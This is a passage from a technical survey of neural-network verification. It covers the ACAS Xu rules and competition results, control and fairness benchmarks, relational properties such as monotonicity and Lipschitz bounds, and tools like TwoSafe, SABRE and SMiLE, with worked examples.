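Reluplex refuted rule 8 by finding an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. Reluplex also refuted rule 2, but that rule was too strict, and they concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

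### The same rules in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers soon used the networks to test their own verifiers. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) presents one of these, ReluVal. The competition now applies rules 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186 problems. Kaulen and colleagues list α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, CORA and nnenum among the tools that attempted them in 2025. MathWorks later ran its own software on that year's benchmark and proved 137 claims, refuted 47 and left two undecided.

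Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 problems in the 2026 competition, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, taking under two minutes per problem. All three used graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement since 2017.

The totals also settle MathWorks' two undecided cases. Both concern rule 2, and the rule must hold in both, since MathWorks had already found 47 counterexamples. This conflicts slightly with the original study, in which Katz and colleagues reported 35 violations on the 36 networks where they checked rule 2 with Reluplex. The newer results imply 34. Rounding is one possible cause, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee soundness.

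Six of the 47 violations come from extending rules 3 and 4 to three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. These networks cover situations where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds. The aircraft pass each other within a second under rule 3 and within about nine seconds under rule 4, so "clear of conflict" seems a sensible answer.

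Sampling works well on a network with only five inputs. SobolBox, a competition entrant that runs the network on well-spread inputs and then searches near the extremes, found 42 of the 47 counterexamples. It also correctly reported 115 rules as true, though its method cannot prove them.

### Controllers, power grids and databases

In several engineering benchmarks, the property to verify is a controller's stability. A common way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state of the system a number, much like its energy. If every step lowers V, the state moves towards equilibrium.

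For example, suppose the state is the pair (x1, x2) from the running example, and at each step both coordinates become 0.4·f(x1, x2). Take V = max(x1, x2). Since f = x1 + max(x1, x2) is never more than 2V, the next value of V is at most 0.8V. At (0, 0), however, V is 0 and cannot fall, so the rule has to exclude a small region around that point. If we exclude the states where V is below 0.1, the rest of the square is L-shaped and therefore not convex, but it is the union of two boxes, x1 ≥ 0.1 and x2 ≥ 0.1.

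The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark applies this idea to a small drone that moves in two dimensions. The input sets are rings of states where V lies between two limits, and the output constraint concerns stability under the controller. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems in 2026. Another small network, trained to approximate the real dynamics, models the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

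Another control benchmark, cersyve, takes the entire bounded state space as its input set. Each network combines the controller, the system's dynamics, and a safety certificate, which marks some states as safe. Two inequalities on the output require that every marked state satisfy the safety constraints and that the system never move from a marked state to an unmarked one. The specification held for six of the 12 problems in 2026 and failed for the other six. The designers supply a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each task, so the even split may mean that fine-tuning repaired every faulty certificate.

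The power-grid benchmark uses a local pre-condition, a box around one demand profile that is known to have a feasible plan. Its post-conditions limit violations of physical constraints. α,β-CROWN solved all but one of the problems, but each answer covers only demand close to the chosen profile.

Database designers can use a network as an index that predicts a record's position from its key. The specification pairs intervals of keys with intervals of positions, and the network must map every key in an interval to a position in the matching one. If it does, there is a limit to how far from the prediction the database may have to search. These rules are easy to write because the sorted records give the correct positions. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in the benchmark that contains them.

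Collins Aerospace supplied a benchmark of networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its rules require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges. The benchmark also includes local rules. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

### Why such rules are rare

ACAS Xu and the two control benchmarks make up only 278 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's regular track. Flinkow and colleagues explain that sensor readings have a physical meaning that pixels lack. An engineer can describe a dangerously close aircraft with a limit on distance, but no list of limits on pixel brightness describes every image of such an aircraft. Alberti and colleagues note that text poses the same problem.

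One way around this is to put an image generator in front of the network. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. Each specification allows the generator's inputs to vary within small ranges and requires the estimate to stay close to the true distance. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 8 of these specifications, refuted 12 and left 1 undecided. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may differ from those of a real camera.

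Writing a safety rule requires someone who knows the correct behaviour, even when the inputs are meaningful. The ACAS Xu researchers had a lookup table to compare with and still wrote a rule that rejected acceptable behaviour on most of the networks.

### What the ten rules leave open

For 40 of the 45 networks, rules 1 to 4 are the only rules. Rules 1 and 2 share a box that takes up about 0.02 percent of the operating region by volume. Neither determines the advice there, because rule 1 limits a score and rule 2 only prevents "clear of conflict" from having the worst score. Rule 3 restricts the advice, but its box takes up about one part in 40 million of the region. The box for rule 4 has no volume because it fixes the intruder's relative heading at exactly 0. These shares weight every combination of inputs equally, so they do not measure how often real encounters fall inside the boxes.

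The box for rule 3 also covers only half of the headings that its description suggests. An intruder with a relative heading of −3.12 is flying almost straight at the aircraft, just like one at 3.12, but only the second is in the box. Adding a second box, with headings from −π to −3.10, would cover the other half. Rule 7, which is false, is the only rule that covers a network's entire operating region.

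Each rule also concerns a single decision, but a real encounter involves a series of decisions, each of which can affect the next. The advice changes the aircraft's course and therefore the next inputs. It also becomes the previous advisory, which can change which network makes the next decision. MathWorks demonstrates a simpler, open-loop test in which both aircraft keep flying straight regardless of the advice. In one scenario, the advice goes from "clear of conflict" to weak right, then strong right, and finally strong left when the aircraft have almost met. This sequence does not show what would have happened if the aircraft had followed the first instruction to turn.

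At the speeds in rule 3, even if the aircraft began a strong turn immediately, it would move only about 22 feet sideways before the two met. Any advice that prevents such a collision has to come earlier, while the aircraft are still outside the box. Katz and colleagues proposed checking that following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart by combining their method with an earlier analysis of the lookup-table controller, which looked for regions where no collision can occur.

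## Global robustness, monotonicity and other rules about pairs of inputs

The ACAS Xu rules cover little of the operating region, partly because someone has to know the right advice for each situation. Relational properties don't require knowing the right output, because they only compare the network's outputs with each other. For example, the rule that a small change in the input must never cause a large change in the score can cover the whole operating region.

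### Two copies side by side

Suppose an engineer wants the score in the running example to change by at most 0.1 whenever each input changes by at most 0.05. No single run can break this rule. Scores of 0.9 and 1.05 are each acceptable on their own, but together they are a counterexample if each input differs by at most 0.05 between the two runs.

A product network turns this rule into an ordinary specification:

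1. Copy the network. The product network has four inputs, x1, x2, x1' and x2', and two outputs, f and f'. Its first weight matrix contains the original matrix twice, with zeros elsewhere, so neither copy affects the other.
2. Describe the allowed pairs. All four inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the differences x1 − x1' and x2 − x2' lie between −0.05 and 0.05. These conditions amount to 12 linear inequalities, so the allowed pairs form a polytope in four dimensions.
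3. Constrain both outputs. The post-condition is −0.1 ≤ f − f' ≤ 0.1, the overlap of two half-spaces.

A counterexample is now a single point with four coordinates, and any verifier that accepts linear constraints on the inputs can search for it.

The set of pairs is convex but not a box, because the range of x1' depends on x1. For verifiers that accept only boxes, Boetius and Leue therefore put a small hand-built network, called a generator here, in front of the two copies. In this case, the generator would take a point x in the square and two shifts between −0.05 and 0.05. It would output x as the first input and x plus the shifts, clipped to the square, as the second. This produces exactly the allowed pairs. ReLUs can do the clipping because it consists of minimums and maximums.

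At the other end, they attach the same kind of layers as for a formula about a single run, which here compute s = 0.1 − |f − f'|. If G is the generator, W is the box of its inputs and S is the network that computes s, the enlarged network is

N(w) = S(x, x', f(x), f(x')), where (x, x') = G(w)

Boetius and Leue proved that f obeys the pair rule if and only if N(w) ≥ 0 for every w in W. The proof substitutes the definitions and works for any fixed number of copies. The theorem gives no limit on how long verification takes. Boetius and Leue recommended α,β-CROWN for the task but left the evaluation to later work.

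### Monotonicity

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. Wurm notes that regulation requires this in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

In the running example, monotonicity in x1 has the pre-condition x1 ≤ x1' and x2 = x2', and the post-condition f ≤ f'. The network satisfies this specification because neither term of f = x1 + max(x1, x2) decreases when x1 increases.

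The equation x2 = x2' is easy to forget. The input set that Boetius and Leue print for monotonicity requires only that the chosen input be at least as high in the second copy, so the other inputs can differ. The pair (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.1) would then count as a counterexample because x1 rises while the score falls from 1.1 to 0.6, even though the score falls because x2 dropped. Feeding the same x2 to both copies rules out such false counterexamples.

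A query about one run of the network can sometimes replace part of a monotonicity rule. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes the verification of an industrial wildfire detector that should respond consistently as a target becomes more intense. For each pair of a background b and a target t, an extra linear layer computes the image b + s·t, so the only remaining input is the intensity s, which ranges from 1 to an upper limit. This kind of query can show that the output stays above a fixed level as s rises. Comparing every intensity with every higher one would require two values of s, and therefore two copies of the network.

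Designers can also guarantee monotonicity without verification. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a common design in which all weights are non-negative and no activation ever decreases, but such networks can have limited expressive power. For example, the running example is monotone in both inputs on the square, even though it has a weight of −1. No ReLU network with only non-negative weights reproduces it exactly, because max(x1, x2) has a kink along the line x1 = x2, and such networks cannot have a kink along a line where both inputs rise together. The paper proposes a different architecture that can approximate any monotone function.

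### Why nearby inputs cannot always share a class

On a connected domain, only a constant classifier can satisfy the most obvious definition of global robustness, which requires any two inputs within δ of each other to receive the same class.

Any two inputs a and b in the unit square can be joined by a straight segment, which can be divided into steps no longer than δ. Under the rule, the class cannot change at any step, so a and b have the same class. Since a and b were arbitrary, all inputs have the same class. The same argument works in any connected domain, although the path may have to bend. In the running example, (0.5, 0.2) scores 1 and is approved, while (0.499, 0.2) scores 0.998 and is refused. Choosing a smaller δ does not help, because inputs on opposite sides of the threshold can be arbitrarily close.

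The argument fails if the domain consists of pieces more than δ apart, which can happen when some inputs are categories, such as loan type. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) discusses two earlier fairness verifiers that divide the inputs by category. Within each piece, the rule still forbids any change of class caused by numerical inputs alone.

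### Limiting the change in score

One fix is to limit the change in score instead of constraining the class. If two inputs are within δ of each other in the l_∞ norm, their scores may differ by at most ε. Boetius and Leue take this version from 2017 work by Katz and colleagues.

In the running example, the rule holds with ε = 2δ. If x1 and x2 each change by at most δ, then max(x1, x2) also changes by at most δ, and x1 + max(x1, x2) changes by at most 2δ. No smaller ε works, because raising both inputs by δ raises the score by exactly 2δ.

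Some pairs still fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but the limit rules this out for any input whose score is more than 2δ from 1, because no input within δ of it can be in the other class. With δ = 0.05, the class is therefore stable wherever the score is below 0.9 or above 1.1. Scores between 0.9 and 1.1 occur on the same 14.5 percent of the square as in the gap rule, and every input there has a neighbour in the other class. Once a verifier has proved the limit, checking whether a decision is stable takes only one run of the network.

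Lipschitz continuity limits the change in score at every distance at once:

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ K·‖x − x'‖ for all x and x' in the domain

The running example satisfies this with K = 2 in the l_∞ norm. A limit for a single δ is weaker. For example, a network whose score rises by 0.1 over a distance of 0.001 and is flat elsewhere satisfies the rule that scores differ by at most 0.1 for inputs within 0.05 of each other, but it has a slope of 100 where the score rises.

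The Lipschitz rule constrains inputs and outputs together, and the set it allows is not convex. The set it forbids is easier to handle because it is a union of two convex sets. With one output and the l_∞ norm, a violation means that f − f' or f' − f exceeds both K·(x_i − x_i') and −K·(x_i − x_i') for every coordinate i. Each of these two cases is an intersection of half-spaces, with four half-spaces in the running example. Since the two inputs play the same role, swapping them turns one case into the other, so ruling out one case rules out both.

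### Abstaining near the boundary

Another fix, which Boetius and Leue take from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), gives the classifier an extra class meaning "not robust here". Any two nearby inputs must then receive the same class, unless at least one of them receives the extra class.

Suppose the running example approves an application when f is at least 1.05, refuses it when f is below 0.95 and abstains otherwise. The scores of an approved and a refused input then differ by more than 0.1, so they cannot be within 0.05 of each other. The network abstains on about 7.4 percent of the square, which is roughly half the area where a small perturbation can change the original decision. The area is smaller because the rule now allows such a perturbation to turn an approval into an abstention.

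Boetius and Leue think this version may suit some applications better than a limit on the score, because it allows the network to be sensitive to inputs such as pure noise. However, a network that always abstains also satisfies the rule, so an engineer has to measure how often the network abstains on realistic inputs.

### Confidence thresholds

Athavale and colleagues use the network's confidence to exclude inputs near the boundary. Confidence is the highest probability that the softmax formula assigns to any class. Their 2024 rule is asymmetric, because it sets a threshold τ for only one of the two inputs:

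if x and x' are within δ and the confidence at x exceeds τ, then x and x' have the same class

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a symmetric version, which applies only if the confidence exceeds τ at both inputs. They argue that this is often enough because a system can pass low-confidence cases to a person. Any network that satisfies the asymmetric rule also satisfies the symmetric one with the same or a higher threshold.

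To apply these rules to the running example, let refusal have the score 2 − f, as in the earlier example with three actions. Approval's score minus refusal's is then 2f − 2. The confidence exceeds 0.6 when the two scores differ by more than ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, which happens when f is more than about 0.203 away from 1.

With δ = 0.15 and τ = 0.6, the symmetric rule holds but the asymmetric rule does not. The network approves the input (0.625, 0), which scores 1.25, with 62 percent confidence, and refuses the nearby input (0.475, 0), which scores 0.95, with 52 percent confidence. This pair violates the asymmetric rule but not the symmetric one, because the confidence of the refusal is below τ. Since scores change by at most 2δ, the asymmetric rule holds for δ up to about 0.101 and the symmetric rule for δ up to about 0.203.

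Raising τ to 0.9 makes both rules true for every δ, but only because they never apply. The network's highest confidence is 88 percent, at f = 0 and f = 2. Athavale and colleagues warn about such empty guarantees in their 2026 paper.

A verifier can enclose the confidence condition in linear inequalities. If the confidence in class j exceeds τ, then j's score exceeds every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). With two classes, the converse also holds. With more classes, the inequalities also admit some outputs with lower confidence, which can cause false alarms but not missed violations. Every violation therefore lies in one of several convex pieces, one for each ordered pair of different classes j and k, where the first copy chooses j and the second chooses k, so five classes give 20 pieces.

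### Bounding the difference between two runs

As with margins, bounding the two outputs separately and subtracting is imprecise. In the running example, it allows a difference of 2 even when δ is tiny. Tracking the difference itself through the layers avoids this.

Let d1 = x1 − x1' and d2 = x2 − x2', both between −δ and δ. The ReLU that receives x1 + x2 is always active, so its outputs in the two copies differ by exactly d1 + d2. The inputs to the other ReLU differ by D = d1 − d2, which lies between −2δ and 2δ. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so the difference between this ReLU's outputs lies between 0 and D.

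These possibilities form two triangles that touch at D = 0, and together they are not convex. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe a standard relaxation that encloses them between two lines. Here the upper line is (D + 2δ)/2, which gives

f − f' ≤ d1 + d2 + (d1 − d2)/2 + δ = 1.5·d1 + 0.5·d2 + δ ≤ 3δ

A similar calculation gives a lower limit of −3δ. The true limit is 2δ, and the verifier can reach it by splitting on the sign of D. If D is positive or zero, the ReLU adds at most D, so f − f' ≤ 2·d1 ≤ 2δ. If D is negative, the ReLU adds nothing, so f − f' ≤ d1 + d2 ≤ 2δ.

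| Method, with δ = 0.05 | Largest possible difference in score |
|---|---|
| Bound each copy exactly, then subtract | 2 |
| Track differences with the relaxation | 0.15 |
| Track differences and split on the sign of D | 0.1 |

Proving monotonicity in x1 requires no split. If x1 rises by r and x2 stays fixed, the input to the second ReLU also rises by r, so its output rises by between 0 and r. The score therefore rises by between r and 2r, which proves the property for the whole square.

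### TwoSafe: from small to medium-sized networks

Athavale and colleagues (2024) build the product network inside Marabou, a general-purpose verifier. Marabou could not handle softmax, so they approximated it with maximums and a sigmoid made of 35 linear pieces. With two classes the approximation is very close, but with five it can underestimate a probability by a third. So to prove the rule for a confidence of 0.9 with five classes, the verifier has to prove it for about 0.56, which is a much stronger claim.

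They tested networks of up to 50 neurons that predicted credit risk, income, reoffending and bar exam results. For the credit network, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the rule above 0.75. They proved the rule for the other three at thresholds above 0.5, in under a minute.

Those three results may be less impressive than they look. The income and bar exam networks have only two classes, so their confidence never falls below 0.5, and a threshold just above 0.5 makes the rule almost the same as the naive one. A network that satisfies this rule either never changes its predicted class as its numerical inputs vary, or has confidence close to 0.5 everywhere within δ of its decision boundary.

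TwoSafe, the 2026 tool, tracks differences with zonotopes. The difficulty lies in describing the pairs of inputs. Take an input between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1. If both copies use the same zonotope, the tool covers only pairs of identical inputs, and a "proof" would be unsound. If the copies use unrelated zonotopes, their inputs can differ by as much as 1. If the second copy's input is the first one's plus a shift, it can reach −0.1 or 1.1, outside the domain. TwoSafe instead writes

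x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2 and x' = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3

where e1, e2 and e3 vary independently between −1 and 1. The shared term moves both inputs together, and the small terms let them differ by up to 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved, with the help of the proof assistant Isabelle, that this covers exactly the allowed pairs.

A verifier also has to split the problem carefully. If it cuts the domain at 0.5 and checks each half separately, it never checks the pair 0.49 and 0.51. TwoSafe splits the ranges of e1, e2 and e3 instead. The resulting pieces overlap slightly, so every pair falls in at least one of them.

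The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each rule within two hours. The lowest threshold in the tests was 0.6.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Perturbation | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LHC: particle types at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
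| HAR: human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The 2024 tool proved both rules for the Law network and nothing else. It ran out of memory on HAR, and on the other two networks it either ran out of time or reported false counterexamples. Athavale and colleagues describe the advance as going from 15 ReLUs to 500, although their 2024 paper mentions networks of up to 50 neurons.

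HAR's inputs run from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of 0.01 is 0.5% of each sensor's range. At that size and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric rule. The asymmetric rule must therefore also fail, although TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking it directly. The HAR network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make some verification problems easier.

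The number of ReLUs does not predict how much work verification takes. TwoSafe needed no splits for any HAR property it proved and usually finished in seconds, but the symmetric rule for ACAS Xu at a threshold of 0.6 took 168,798 splits and almost two hours.

The "global" ACAS Xu result also covers only the small box from rule 1. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs that reach the required confidence and found some for every network except ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu guarantee may therefore hold only because no input reaches that confidence.

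### SABRE: splitting on differences

Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, checks the limit on score changes. It first runs RaVeN, an earlier verifier that bounds differences without splitting. If RaVeN's bound is too weak, SABRE splits on the sign of a difference, as in the calculation with D above, instead of on whether a ReLU in one copy is active. In a small example of theirs, splitting on one copy's ReLU gives an output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the sign of a difference narrows the range to −0.067 to 0.15.

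The evaluation of SABRE covers 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs. The last three columns count only problems that RaVeN could not solve. "One copy" refers to two versions of the usual splitting method.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | One copy, version 1 | One copy, version 2 | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 9 | 67 |
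| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 31 | 23 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 24 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 93 | 98 | 204 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39 percent. Which difference SABRE splits also matters, since a version that chose at random solved only 116 problems beyond those RaVeN solved.

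On CIFAR-10, the usual method did better overall. It solved 16 problems to SABRE's 5 when the two images could differ by at most 1/256 per pixel, but 4 to SABRE's 8 when the limit was 3/256. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting a difference achieves little when the difference is already small, especially in a network with many unstable ReLUs.

SABRE is incomplete because, even when the sign of every difference is known, the difference between a ReLU's two outputs can be anything from zero to the full difference between its inputs. This uncertainty is harmless in the running example, but it can build up in a deep network. Splitting on individual ReLUs would eventually remove it, and Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining splitting with SABRE.

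Each of their image problems compares pairs of images inside a small box around a seed image, with a radius of at most 12/256. The properties are therefore relational but local, even though they are called global.

### Building the property into the network

In *SMiLE*, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) train networks from the start to satisfy a rule about pairs of inputs. They write many such rules in one form, with fixed limits on the difference between the two inputs in each coordinate and on the difference between the two outputs. These limits are linear, so the sets of input pairs and output pairs they define are convex.

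| Rule | Difference between inputs, x' − x'' | Difference between outputs, f(x') − f(x'') |
|---|---|---|
| Limited change in score | −δ to δ in every coordinate | −ε to ε |
| Monotonicity | zero or negative in the chosen coordinates, zero in the others | zero or negative |

Fairness also fits this form if the two inputs may differ only in a protected feature. A Lipschitz rule does not, because the allowed difference between the outputs depends on the distance between the inputs.

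A SMiLE network contains a large main network of any design and two much simpler networks, which compute a lower and an upper limit for each of the main network's outputs. The system clips the outputs to these limits and passes them to a final linear layer. The clipped outputs always stay within the limits, so a solver only has to examine the simple networks and the linear layer to prove the rule. Leaving out the main network can make the rule stricter than necessary, because the solver has to allow for values that the main network would never produce.

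During training, the solver searches for pairs of inputs that could break the rule, and the training penalises them. A final phase repeats the search and adjusts the weights until the solver proves that no such pair remains. The solver completed this proof for all the networks that Francobaldi and colleagues report.

The monotonicity experiment used data from nine curves of the form y = x + α·sin(ωx). Eight of them have αω greater than 1, so they fall in places. SMiLE fitted a rising curve to each of the nine, with acceptable accuracy even where the data strongly violated monotonicity.

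For robustness, they trained networks to tell whether an MNIST digit is a zero, and limited how far the score could change under a perturbation of up to δ. If an image's score is further from the decision threshold than this limit, no such perturbation can change the decision, as in the running example. With this check, SMiLE classified and certified the test images in 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP, a training method that certifies each image separately.

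CROWN-IBP was more accurate, however. The table gives the percentage of images that each method both classified correctly and certified.

| Perturbation δ | SMiLE | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.6 | 99.9 |
| 0.05 | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 99.0 |

About one digit in ten is a zero, so a network that always output "not zero" would be right on roughly 90 percent of the images and perfectly robust at any δ. At δ = 0.1, SMiLE's certified accuracy is hardly better than this baseline.

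## Individual fairness as a rule about similar people

When a network's inputs describe people, somebody has to decide which differences between them may affect the outcome. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed that a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. Researchers call this individual fairness, while group fairness compares averages such as approval rates. Like the other rules about pairs, individual fairness doesn't require anyone to know the right decision for any person.

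### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and colleagues allow classifiers to decide partly at random, so M(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. A metric d gives the distance between any two people on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier is fair if

D(M(x), M(x')) ≤ d(x, x') for all x and x'

where D measures how far apart the two lists are. With two outcomes, D is the difference between the two approval probabilities. Two people at a distance of 0.1 may have chances of 60 and 70 percent, but not 60 and 75 percent. This is a Lipschitz condition with K = 1.

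Suppose that x1 in the running example measures an applicant's merit, x2 is a sensitive attribute with the value 0 or 1, and the system approves with probability f/2. If d is the l_∞ distance, the condition holds because f changes by at most twice that distance. But two people with different values of x2 are always at distance 1, so the condition allows any difference between their chances of approval. If d ignores x2 and equals |x1 − x1'|, people with equal merit must have equal chances. At a merit of 0.3, the chances are 30 and 65 percent for the two values of x2, so the system violates the condition.

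Most classifiers are deterministic, so D is 0 when two decisions agree and 1 when they differ. Any two people less than 1 apart must therefore receive the same decision. If merit varies continuously, the stepping argument from the previous section rules out every classifier except those that give everyone the same decision. Verification researchers therefore tend to use a narrower rule that applies only to a specified set of similar pairs.

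### The flip test

In the narrowest version, two people are similar if they differ only in the sensitive attribute. This amounts to flipping the attribute and checking whether the decision changes:

- pre-condition: x and x' are valid inputs, and x_i = x_i' for every attribute i that is not sensitive
- post-condition: the network approves both or refuses both

If the sensitive attribute is continuous, such as age, the pre-condition is a polytope because it consists of linear equations inside a box. If the attribute is 0 or 1, we can fix x2 = 0 in one copy and x2' = 1 in the other, which also gives a polytope. Some definitions, such as the one in *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), require the sensitive attribute to differ between the two copies. For a continuous attribute, this removes the pairs with equal values from the middle of the set and makes it non-convex. Keeping those pairs doesn't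 affect the result, since two identical inputs always receive the same decision.

The post-condition is not convex, but its forbidden set has only two convex pieces, one for each way the decisions can differ.

In the running example, f equals 2·x1 when x2 = 0 and x1 + 1 when x2 = 1. The network therefore approves everyone with x2 = 1, but approves people with x2 = 0 only if their merit x1 is at least 0.5. At x1 = 0.3 the scores are 0.6 and 1.3, so the decisions differ. The flip test holds exactly when x1 is at least 0.5.

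### Tolerances and learned distances

The flip test does not cover two applicants who differ in sex and by one day in age. Biswas and Rajan's second definition covers such pairs by letting each of the other attributes differ by up to a tolerance ε_i, such as five years for age. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) requires |x_i − x_i'| ≤ δ_i for every attribute, with δ_i set to zero where the values must match exactly. These are linear inequalities, so for numerical attributes the set of pairs is still a polytope.

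Tolerances make the rule much stricter than it looks. If merit is continuous and similar people may differ in it by even 0.01, the stepping argument applies again, and only a network that ignores merit can satisfy the rule. The rule is less strict if an attribute's possible values are further apart than its tolerance, or if the rule covers only small regions around particular people.

A third version uses a distance that weighs the attributes, often with weights learned from data. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, support several, including the Mahalanobis distance, which calls two people similar if

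(x − x')ᵀ S (x − x') ≤ ε²

The matrix S can weight each attribute separately and can also let a difference in one attribute offset a difference in another. Suppose only people with x2 = 1 receive coaching, which adds 0.1 to their measured merit, x1. The distance |(x1 − x1') − 0.1·(x2 − x2')| corrects for this, so (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 1) are at a distance of 0, while (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 1) are at a distance of 0.1.

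Benussi and colleagues avoid the stepping argument by requiring that similar people's scores differ by at most δ, instead of constraining decisions. In the running example, flipping x2 changes the score by 1 − x1, so the smallest δ that works for the flip test is 1.

| Version | Set of similar pairs | Output constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sensitive attribute differs | polytope, or one polytope per pair of values | same decision: not convex, but the forbidden set is two convex pieces |
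| Other attributes may differ within tolerances | polytope, or a union of them | same decision |
| Weighted (Mahalanobis) distance at most ε | convex with a curved boundary, so linear tools must enclose it | scores differ by at most δ: convex |
| Distance between the outputs of a second network | usually not convex | scores differ by at most δ |
| Full Lipschitz condition | all pairs | not convex, but with two outcomes and a convex d the forbidden set is two convex pieces |

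### Attributes that are categories

Race, occupation and marital status have no natural order and no values between their categories. Networks usually receive such an attribute as several inputs, one per category, with exactly one set to 1 and the others to 0. The valid encodings are isolated points, so the set of pairs of similar people is not convex.

One solution is to enumerate the combinations of categories. Khedr and Shoukry check one piece of the input space for each combination and let the numerical attributes vary inside it. The number of pieces is manageable for small data sets. Their published percentages are consistent with 36 pieces for one data set and 81 for another. A sensitive attribute with k values gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Five races give 10 pairs, and the ten combinations of five races and two sexes give 45. A verifier can avoid most of these comparisons by bounding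 the score once for each value and checking that all the bounds lie on the same side of the threshold.

The other solution is to relax the attribute, letting its inputs take any non-negative values that add up to 1. These values form the convex hull of the valid points, so a counterexample may describe someone who is half married and half divorced. For example, if the score is 0.5 + |x2 − 0.5| and the threshold is the usual 1, the network approves at both x2 = 0 and x2 = 1, so the flip test holds. But a verifier that lets x2 vary between 0 and 1 finds a false violation at 0.5. The running example avoids this false alarm because its score never falls as x2 rises.

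Some studies simplify the attribute before training. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, reduce race to white and non-white for one data set and use a binary age for two others. Their certificates for those networks therefore do not cover differences within the merged groups.

### Flipping an attribute is not imagining a different life

Kim and colleagues describe the flip test as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017. The two are equivalent only if the sensitive attribute has no effect on the other inputs. Counterfactual fairness compares the decision a person received with the one they would have received if the attribute had been different, along with everything in their life that depends on it. This comparison requires a causal model.

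Suppose each applicant has an ability a, and better schooling adds 0.2 to the measured merit of those with x2 = 1, so that x1 = a + 0.2·x2. A network that approves whenever x1 is at least 0.5 passes the flip test, because it never uses x2. But it refuses an applicant with a = 0.4 and x2 = 0, whose measured merit is 0.4. With x2 = 1, the same person would have had a measured merit of 0.6 and been approved, so the network is counterfactually unfair.

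A network that approves when x1 − 0.2·x2 is at least 0.5 gives the opposite result. Its decision depends only on ability, so it is counterfactually fair, but it fails the flip test because at a measured merit of 0.6 it approves people with x2 = 0 and refuses people with x2 = 1.

With a causal model this simple, counterfactual fairness fits the convex form as easily as the flip test does. The pre-condition becomes x2 = 0, x2' = 1 and x1' = x1 + 0.2, which is still a polytope, though the 0.2 is hard to defend.

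### Fairness verifiers

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) introduced Libra, which checks the flip test without a product network. Libra works backwards from each decision to the inputs that lead to it, removes the sensitive attribute from both sets, and checks whether they overlap. In the running example, the approved inputs are those with x2 = 1 or x1 ≥ 0.5. Once x2 is removed, the approved inputs cover every level of merit and the refused inputs cover merits below 0.5. The sets overlap below 0.5, where the network is unfair.

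Working backwards exactly means considering every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, so Libra first divides the non-sensitive inputs into boxes in which few ReLUs are unstable. It sets aside boxes that would exceed its budget. To test Libra, Urban and colleagues altered a set of German credit records by randomly giving bad scores to people aged 60 and over who asked for more than 1,000 euros. For large loans, Libra found about three times as much age bias in networks trained on these records as in networks trained on a fair version of them.

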